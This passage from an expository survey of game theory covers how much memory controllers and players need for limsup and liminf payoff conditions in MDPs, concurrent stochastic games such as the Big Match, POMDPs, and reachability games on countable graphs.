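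The ε-optimal bound extends to the other four limsup conditions. For limsup TP = +∞, the controller must bring the sum to at least i infinitely often for every i, which is again an infinite list of Büchi conditions. The controller can replace each of limsup MP > 0, limsup TP > 0 and limsup TP > −∞ with a non-strict condition by fixing a margin or a lowest level, which lowers the probability of winning by at most ε. As shown earlier, the controller cannot do this against an opponent.

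Two lower bounds follow from MDPs already described. The first is that the controller needs the bit even if it has both counters. In the chain of trees, each state determines the number n of steps taken so far, so we can choose rewards whose sum is 0 in goal states and −n in all others. For example, a move from an ordinary state at step 9 to a goal state at step 10 gets reward 9, and a move from there to an ordinary state gets −11. The average is 0 in goal states and −1 elsewhere, so limsup MP ≥ 0 and limsup TP ≥ 0 both hold exactly when the play visits goal states infinitely often. The state determines both counters, so a controller with no other memory wins with probability 0.

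The second shows that a reward counter with finite memory is not enough. It uses the previous section's MDP, where the controller climbs, turns back and may fall into a sink. The state determines the sum of rewards, so a reward counter adds no information, and a controller with finite memory almost surely ends up in the sink or climbs forever. In both cases the average tends to −1, which violates the limsup conditions as well.

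The reward counter is harder to assess. For optimal strategies and limsup TP ≥ 0, a step counter with finite memory cannot replace it. Suppose chance picks a number n, then an integer reward sum from −1 to −n, and every such sum leads to the same state uₙ after the same number of steps. In uₙ the controller picks a number j from 1 to n and receives +j with probability 1 − j/(n + 1) and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0. If the sum is −i, only j = i is optimal, so the controller needs at least n memory states in uₙ, and n has no upper limit.

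This example doesn't rule out ε-optimal strategies with finite memory, because large n are unlikely. It is open whether a step counter with finite memory is enough for ε-optimal strategies under limsup TP ≥ 0. The same question is open for both optimal and ε-optimal strategies under limsup MP ≥ 0.

The two chains of gadgets from the previous section cannot settle the question, because both become easy under limsup. In the chain with varying rewards, the controller can always pick the highest branch without risk. Whenever the random reward that follows is positive, it outweighs all earlier losses, so the sum is positive infinitely often. In the chain with varying time, the sum returns to 0 after every gadget, whatever the controller does. The controller therefore wins both chains almost surely without memory.

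### Expected limsup and expected liminf

If the controller instead scores each play by the limsup or liminf of its rewards and maximises the expected score, optimal strategies need no more memory than for the threshold conditions. In 2020, Sudderth had proved that an optimal strategy for the expected limsup, if one exists, can be deterministic and use only a step counter. Two questions remained:

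- If an optimal strategy for the expected limsup exists from every state, is there also an optimal memoryless one, possibly randomised?
- Is a step counter always enough for optimal strategies for the expected liminf? Sudderth had proved this only for MDPs in which the controller makes choices in finitely many states.

Mayr and Munday answer yes to both. For the expected liminf on finitely branching MDPs, they also show that a deterministic memoryless strategy is enough.

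The proof assumes bounded rewards and attaches them to states instead of edges. It uses a known description of optimal strategies for the expected limsup. A strategy is optimal exactly when it never moves to a state of lower value and, with probability 1, for every ε > 0, the reward of the current state is infinitely often at least the state's value minus ε. For the expected liminf, the reward must eventually stay at or above this bound.

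The second requirement is itself a threshold condition. The proof keeps only the states and edges that some optimal strategy uses, so that no move loses value, and replaces each state's reward r by min(r − v, 0), where v is the state's value. For example, a state with value 5 and reward 4.75 gets the new reward −0.25. The proof also rounds the new rewards to powers of 2 and cuts them off at −1. In the resulting MDP, a strategy is optimal for the expected limsup exactly when it satisfies limsup PP ≥ 0 almost surely for the new rewards, so the theorem on optimal strategies applies. The argument for the expected liminf is the same, with liminf PP ≥ 0.

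The lower bounds carry over too. In the MDP where the controller returns from rᵢ with reward −1/i, the best expected limsup is 0, and every deterministic strategy with finite memory gets less. For the expected liminf with infinite branching, the lower bound comes from the earlier MDP in which the controller repeatedly picks a number i and the play visits t with probability 2⁻ⁱ. If t has reward −1 and all other states have reward 1, a controller with a step counter gets an expected liminf of 1, and a controller with finite memory gets −1.

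The answer to Sudderth's first question depends on the usual rule that the probability that one of countably many disjoint events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, who developed a theory of gambling without this rule, had found a counterexample in their setting. The randomised memoryless strategy mixes infinitely many deterministic strategies, and the proof that it wins uses the rule.

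The reduction works only in one direction, because an MDP can have optimal strategies for the threshold condition but none for the expected payoff. Suppose the controller moves through s₁, s₂, s₃, … with reward 0 and can stop in any sₙ to receive 1 − 1/n forever. Every strategy satisfies limsup PP ≥ 0, but the supremum of the expected limsup is 1, which no strategy attains.

It is open in general how much memory ε-optimal strategies need for the expected limsup and liminf. If all rewards are 0 or 1, the limsup problem is the Büchi problem, for which a step counter and one bit are enough, and the liminf problem is the co-Büchi problem, for which a step counter is enough. The lower bounds for these special cases also apply to arbitrary rewards.

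## Simultaneous moves, hidden states and opponents in infinite stochastic games

On a finite graph where two players take turns and see the current state, neither needs memory for a single mean payoff, and liminf and limsup give the same value. Players may need memory when they move at the same time. The two limits can give different values when a controller cannot see the state. On infinite graphs with both chance and an opponent, a player may need infinite memory even to reach a target.

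### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the *Big Match* in 1957. In each round, Player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and Player 1 predicts the choice without seeing it. A correct prediction gives reward 1 and a wrong one gives reward 0. Once Player 1 predicts 1, every later reward is the same as in that round:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 predicts 0 | 1, play goes on | 0, play goes on |
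| Player 1 predicts 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Player 1 wants a high expected long-run average. Player 2 can keep it at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. If Player 1 ever predicts 1, the payoff is then 1 forever or 0 forever with equal probability, and otherwise the average converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

If the game has a known number of rounds, Player 1 can secure 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain. With a discount factor β, Player 1 can secure 1/2 without memory by predicting 1 with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β) in every round. This probability is about 0.0099 for β = 0.99 and tends to 0 as β tends to 1. Because it changes with β, no memoryless strategy is optimal for every β close enough to 1, unlike in finite turn-based games. Never predicting 1 guarantees Player 1 only 0 in the infinite game, because Player 2 can choose 1 in every round.

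### Memory that guarantees nothing

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, point out that Player 1 has to take past play into account to guarantee any average above 0. Several simple kinds of strategy fail, because for every δ > 0 Player 2 can push the expected average below δ:

- With only a step counter, Player 1 predicts 1 with some probability pₜ in round t. If these probabilities have an infinite sum, Player 2 always chooses 0, and Player 1 eventually makes a wrong prediction of 1 with probability 1. If the sum is finite, Player 2 chooses 0 until the remaining probabilities add up to less than δ, and then always chooses 1. Memoryless strategies are the case where all pₜ are equal.
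- With only a reward counter, Player 1 predicts 1 with a probability p(s) that depends on the sum s. If p(s) = 0 for some s, Player 2 chooses 0 until the sum reaches s and then always chooses 1. If all p(s) are positive with an infinite sum, Player 2 always chooses 0. If the sum is finite, Player 2 chooses 0 until the remaining p(s) add up to very little, and then puts longer and longer runs of 1s between the 0s. The runs can grow so slowly that Player 1 is unlikely ever to predict 1, while the average still tends to 0.
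- With only finite memory, Player 1 fails even if Player 2 cannot see the memory. Player 2 first chooses 1 with a small probability in every round and 0 otherwise. After enough rounds, Player 1 has almost certainly either predicted 1, most likely wrongly, or reached memory states from which they never predict 1 whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 then always chooses 1.

### A counter that works

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found near-optimal strategies for the Big Match in 1968. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a closely related game. Player 1 starts a counter n at some number N, raises it by 1 whenever Player 2 chooses 0, and lowers it by 1 whenever Player 2 chooses 1. In each round, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)². Player 1 therefore takes less risk after correctly predicting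 0 and more after wrongly predicting it.

To see why this works in the Big Match, give every position a score. The score is 1 after a correct prediction of 1, 0 after a wrong one, and n/(2n + 2) as long as Player 1 has not predicted 1. The expected score after the next round does not depend on what Player 2 chooses. For n = 3, the score is 3/8 and Player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/16:

| Player 2 chooses | Score if Player 1 predicts 1 | Score if Player 1 predicts 0 | Expected score |
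|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/5 (n = 4) | 15/16 · 2/5 = 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 (n = 2) | 1/16 + 15/16 · 1/3 = 3/8 |

The expected score never falls below its starting value N/(2N + 2), though it can rise when n = 0, where Player 1 predicts 1 for certain. If Player 1 never predicts 1, the score stays below 1/2. Therefore, the probability of correctly predicting 1, plus half the probability of never predicting 1, is at least N/(2N + 2).

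In a play where Player 1 never predicts 1, the counter never falls below 0, so the number of 1s Player 2 has chosen never exceeds the number of 0s by more than N. The liminf average is therefore at least 1/2. Over all plays, the expected liminf average is thus at least N/(2N + 2), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. Player 2's coin tosses keep even the expected limsup average to at most 1/2, so the value is 1/2 under both limits.

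While play continues, the sum of rewards is the number of times Player 2 has chosen 0, so n = N + 2 × (sum of rewards) − (number of steps). A step counter and a reward counter are therefore enough for near-optimal play, but neither guarantees anything alone.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that liminf and limsup give the same value in every finite concurrent stochastic game.

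### Memory that the opponent can see

Player 1 needs much less memory if it is hidden from the opponent. Memory is *public* if the opponent can see it or work it out, and *private* otherwise. Memory with deterministic updates is always public, because an opponent who knows the strategy can compute the memory state from the play. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman had shown in an earlier paper that a step counter and one private bit with random updates are enough for near-optimal play in the Big Match.

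In their 2025 paper, they prove that a step counter and any finite amount of public memory guarantee nothing above 0. Suppose Player 1 has M memory states and Player 2 can see the current one:

1. Player 2 starts with the plan of always choosing 0. Player 1 gets a noticeable reward at late steps only if there is a noticeable probability that they have still not predicted 1.
2. At each such step, at least one memory state has a probability above some fixed level. Player 1 can predict 1 only once, so the probabilities of predicting 1 in these memory states have a finite sum. From some step on, the remaining sum is as small as Player 2 likes.
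3. Player 2 makes a new plan, which is to choose 1 in exactly these memory states from that step on, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is very unlikely to predict 1 correctly there.
4. If the new plan still gives Player 1 a noticeable reward at some late steps, Player 2 changes it in the same way, and so on. At any late step, each such change adds a memory state in which Player 2 chooses 1. Since there are only M of them, at most M + 1 plans give Player 1 a noticeable reward at that step.
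5. Player 2 picks one plan at random from a list much longer than M. The expected reward is then small at every late step.

Player 2 needs to see the memory to follow these plans, so a private bit can help even when no number of public bits would.

Hansen and colleagues show that in every finite concurrent stochastic game, Player 1 has near-optimal strategies that, with probability close to 1, use at most a constant times log n public memory states in the first n steps, for all n. These strategies need no step counter. They modify the strategy of Mertens and Neyman, in which Player 1 acts at each step as if later rewards were discounted. The discount factor depends on a counter that goes up after good rewards and down after bad ones, and a higher count makes Player 1 more patient.

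Hansen and colleagues restrict the counter to the values M, γM, γ²M and so on, where M is a large constant and γ is slightly above 1. The updates are random but have the same expected size as exact ones. For example, with γ = 1.01 and the counter at 1,000, instead of adding 0.5, Player 1 adds 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves the counter unchanged. About 700 values cover the range from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In the Big Match, Player 1 needs a number of memory states proportional to n if the updates are deterministic and ignore the step count.

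The new strategies keep the expected average within ε of the value from some step on. The expected limsup average is therefore also within ε of the value, because the expected limsup of a bounded sequence is at least the limsup of its expectations. This inequality can fail for liminf, and it is open whether on the order of log n public memory states are enough in that case.

It is also open whether a step counter and finite private memory are enough in every finite concurrent stochastic game. They are enough in *absorbing games* such as the Big Match, which have only one state that play can leave.

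Without a step counter, finite memory sometimes gives no advantage over memoryless strategies. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014), in *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, study games with rewards between 0 and 1 in which Player 1 wants to bring the expected average reward arbitrarily close to 1. They prove that if finite-memory strategies can do this, so can memoryless ones, though these may need doubly exponentially small probabilities. In one of their four-state games, no memoryless strategy guarantees a positive average, but strategies with infinite memory get arbitrarily close to 1.

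### Good rewards infinitely often

For single rewards, simultaneous moves can make liminf and limsup as different as possible. In the following game, based on the "hide-or-run" game of P. R. Kumar and T. H. Shiau, Player 1 hides or runs while Player 2 throws a snowball or waits:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 runs | 0 | −1 forever |

If Player 2 tosses a fair coin in every round, the reward is −1 infinitely often with probability 1, so Player 1 almost surely loses under liminf PP ≥ 0. Under limsup PP ≥ 0, Player 1 needs only infinitely many rewards of 0, and the value is 1.

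A step counter alone does not help Player 1. If Player 1's probabilities of running sum to infinity, Player 2 always throws and hits with probability 1. If the sum is finite, Player 2 always waits, and Player 1 almost surely runs only finitely often. Finite public memory alone also fails, because Player 2 can throw in the memory states where Player 1 might run and wait in the others. Player 1 then gets reward 0 only from throws that miss, and each throw hits with at least some fixed positive probability.

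With a step counter and one bit, Player 1 can win with probability at least 1 − ε. Player 1 divides the game into phases and uses the bit to record whether the current phase has already given a reward of 0. Until it has, Player 1 runs with probability ε · 2⁻ᵏ in each round of phase k, then hides until the phase ends. Player 2's first throw in a phase either hits, with probability ε · 2⁻ᵏ, or gives Player 1 a reward of 0, so the total risk is at most ε. If the phases are long enough, Player 1 gets a reward of 0 with probability at least 1/2 in each phase where Player 2 only waits. Player 1 therefore gets a reward of 0 in infinitely many phases unless a throw hits.

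In this strategy, the bit has the same purpose as in the chain of trees from the section on limsup conditions in MDPs.

### Waiting in hidden states

In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the controller receives a signal after each step instead of seeing the current state. *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2020) gives a POMDP with two states where the choice of limit changes the value. State α gives reward 0 and state β gives reward 1. The controller can stay or switch, and the signal is always the same. The play starts in α or β with probability 1/2 each.

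For any sequence of moves, the rewards from the two start states add up to 1 at every step, and so do the two running averages. The two liminf averages therefore add up to at most 1, so the expected liminf is at most 1/2. The controller gets exactly 1/2 by never switching.

For limsup, the controller can do better by waiting longer and longer between switches. Venel and Ziliotto let the nth wait last 2 to the power n² steps, that is, 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on. Just after each switch, the averages are:

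| Steps so far | Average from α | Average from β |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 533 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 66,070 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

From every starting state, the average comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0 infinitely often. The limsup value is therefore 1, and the same strategy has a liminf average of 0.

The expected reward is 1/2 at every step, but the controller gains because the limsup is determined by each play's best moments, which depend on the hidden start state. Another of Venel and Ziliotto's examples shows this more directly. A hidden state, α or β with equal probability, never changes, and the controller gets reward 1 for each correct guess. If we count only the first m steps when the state is α, and only the next m steps when it is β, a controller who guesses α for m steps and then β for m steps always scores 1.

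A finite-memory strategy cannot exploit these moments, because the liminf and limsup then agree with probability 1, as they do when the controller sees the state. Its expected limsup therefore never exceeds the liminf value, which is 1/2 in the example with α and β. For liminf, some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the value in every finite POMDP, for every ε > 0. Venel and Ziliotto cite this as an earlier theorem.

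Venel and Ziliotto prove that the two values agree in every finite POMDP where the controller observes the rewards. In the example, a controller who could observe the rewards would move to β and stay there, which gives an average of 1 under both limits. The values also agree if we replace each reward by its expected value given what the controller has seen so far, which is always 1/2 in the example.

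### Reaching a target on an infinite graph

When a game has both chance and an opponent, a player may need memory even to reach a target state. Kiefer and colleagues study this problem on countable graphs, starting from a version of the Big Match with states c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where Player 1 wins by reaching c₀. If Player 1 predicts 1, the play jumps to c₀ when Player 2 chooses 1, and Player 1 loses when Player 2 chooses 0. If Player 1 predicts 0, the play moves from cᵢ to cᵢ₋₁ when Player 2 chooses 0, and to cᵢ₊₁ when Player 2 chooses 1.

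The counter strategy from the Big Match works here without memory if Player 1 knows the start state cₓ, because the current state shows how far the play has moved up or down. Player 1 then wins with probability at least N/(2N + 2).

No single memoryless strategy is good from all start states. Let f(i) be the probability that Player 1 predicts 1 in cᵢ. If these probabilities have a finite sum, Player 2 always chooses 1, and from a high enough start state the play climbs forever with probability close to 1. If the sum is infinite, Player 2 always chooses 0, and from a high enough start state Player 1 makes a wrong prediction on the way down with probability close to 1. In both cases, Player 1's probability of winning tends to 0 as the start state moves up.

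Kiefer and colleagues convert this into a turn-based game. In each cᵢ, Player 1 climbs a ladder to pick a number j, and then Player 2 chooses 0 or 1. Chance then makes Player 1's prediction, which is 1 with probability 1/j. Revealing this probability doesn't hurt Player 1, since a good strategy has to work against an opponent who knows it.

The table shows how much memory is enough for ε-optimal strategies in such games:

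| Game | For one start state | One strategy for all start states |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | none | none |
| turn-based, finitely branching | none | one bit |
| concurrent, finitely many moves per state | none, with randomisation | one bit, with randomisation |
| turn-based, infinite branching for Player 2 | step counter and finite memory not enough | step counter and finite memory not enough |

### How infinite branching defeats finite memory

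To prove the last row, Kiefer and colleagues add a state u in which Player 2 picks any cᵢ, and a wrong prediction by Player 1 returns the play to u instead of ending it. Player 1 can now win almost surely by remembering which cᵢ Player 2 picked in each attempt. The counter strategy for that cᵢ succeeds within some fixed number of steps with probability at least 1/4. If it has not succeeded by then, Player 1 predicts 1 for certain, which either wins or returns the play to u for another attempt.

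A player without memory does badly from high start states, so Player 2 picks higher and higher ones. Player 2 keeps the probability of success in the kth attempt below ε · 2⁻ᵏ, so these probabilities sum to less than ε.

Two further changes defeat a step counter and finite memory:

1. Player 2 can delay the play for any finite number of steps before it enters a state cᵢ. For each i, the probability that Player 1 predicts 1 at step t comes close to some fixed number again and again as t grows. Player 2 waits for such steps, so the step counter is of almost no use to Player 1.
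2. In each cᵢ, Player 1 first has to win a separate copy of a game that already defeats every strategy with a step counter and k memory states. Kiefer and colleagues show that the resulting game defeats k + 1 memory states.

The second change works because Player 1 needs the same memory for both the inner and the outer game. If predictions of 1 become rare enough in the outer game, then for every position in the inner game there is a memory state that almost always leads to a prediction of 0. If Player 1 uses that memory state, they will almost certainly not win the outer game in this round. If they avoid it, only k memory states remain for the inner game, which they then almost certainly lose. Private memory does not help, because Player 2 can guess the memory state correctly with probability at least 1/(k + 1).

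In the final game, Player 2 first picks k, and play then enters the game in which k memory states are not enough for Player 1. Player 1 can win almost surely from every state. But if Player 1 uses only a step counter and finite private memory, Player 2 can hold Player 1's probability of winning below any ε > 0.

### What this means for liminf and limsup

Suppose every step before the target has reward −1 and every step after it has reward 1. Then each of the twelve conditions on mean and total payoff holds exactly when the play reaches the target. Until then, the sum of rewards is the negative of the step count, so a reward counter adds no information to a step counter. If the opponent has infinite branching, a step counter, a reward counter and finite private memory together are therefore not enough for any of the twelve conditions. This includes liminf MP > 0, which needs no memory on any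 graph without chance.

For liminf conditions on single rewards, a step counter with finite private memory may not be enough for Player 1, even in finitely branching games with rewards −1 and 1. Kiefer and colleagues replace each of Player 2's infinite choices by a ladder whose steps have reward 1. The target has a loop with reward 1, and all other rewards are −1. Player 1 therefore satisfies liminf PP > 0 exactly when the play reaches the target or Player 2 climbs a ladder forever, so Player 2 must eventually leave every ladder. The ladders change the number of steps, but Player 2's delays still make the step counter useless.

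This replacement does not work for limsup. If the ladder steps have reward 1, Player 1 wins whenever the play uses ladders infinitely often, and if they have reward −1, Player 2 can climb forever and win. With these rewards, limsup PP > 0 is a Büchi condition. By the earlier result on Büchi conditions in concurrent games, a step counter and one public bit are enough when each player has finitely many moves in every state. Adding an opponent reverses which condition needs more, since in finitely branching MDPs the limsup condition needs this memory and the liminf condition needs none.

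If the players compete over the expected liminf of the rewards instead, Player 1 also needs infinite memory in the game with ladders. Reversing the sign of every reward gives the same result for a player who wants a low expected limsup, which answers a question that Piercesare Secchi asked in 1998.

Finite memory can be useless to Player 1 for reaching a target only if Player 2 chooses among infinitely many options infinitely often in a play. If every play contains only finitely many such choices, Player 1 has an ε-optimal strategy that uses one public bit of memory. For example, if Player 2 picks the start state cᵢ only once, Player 1 can win with probability close to 1/2 or higher using one bit, but if Player 1 has no memory, Player 2 can push this probability arbitrarily close to 0.
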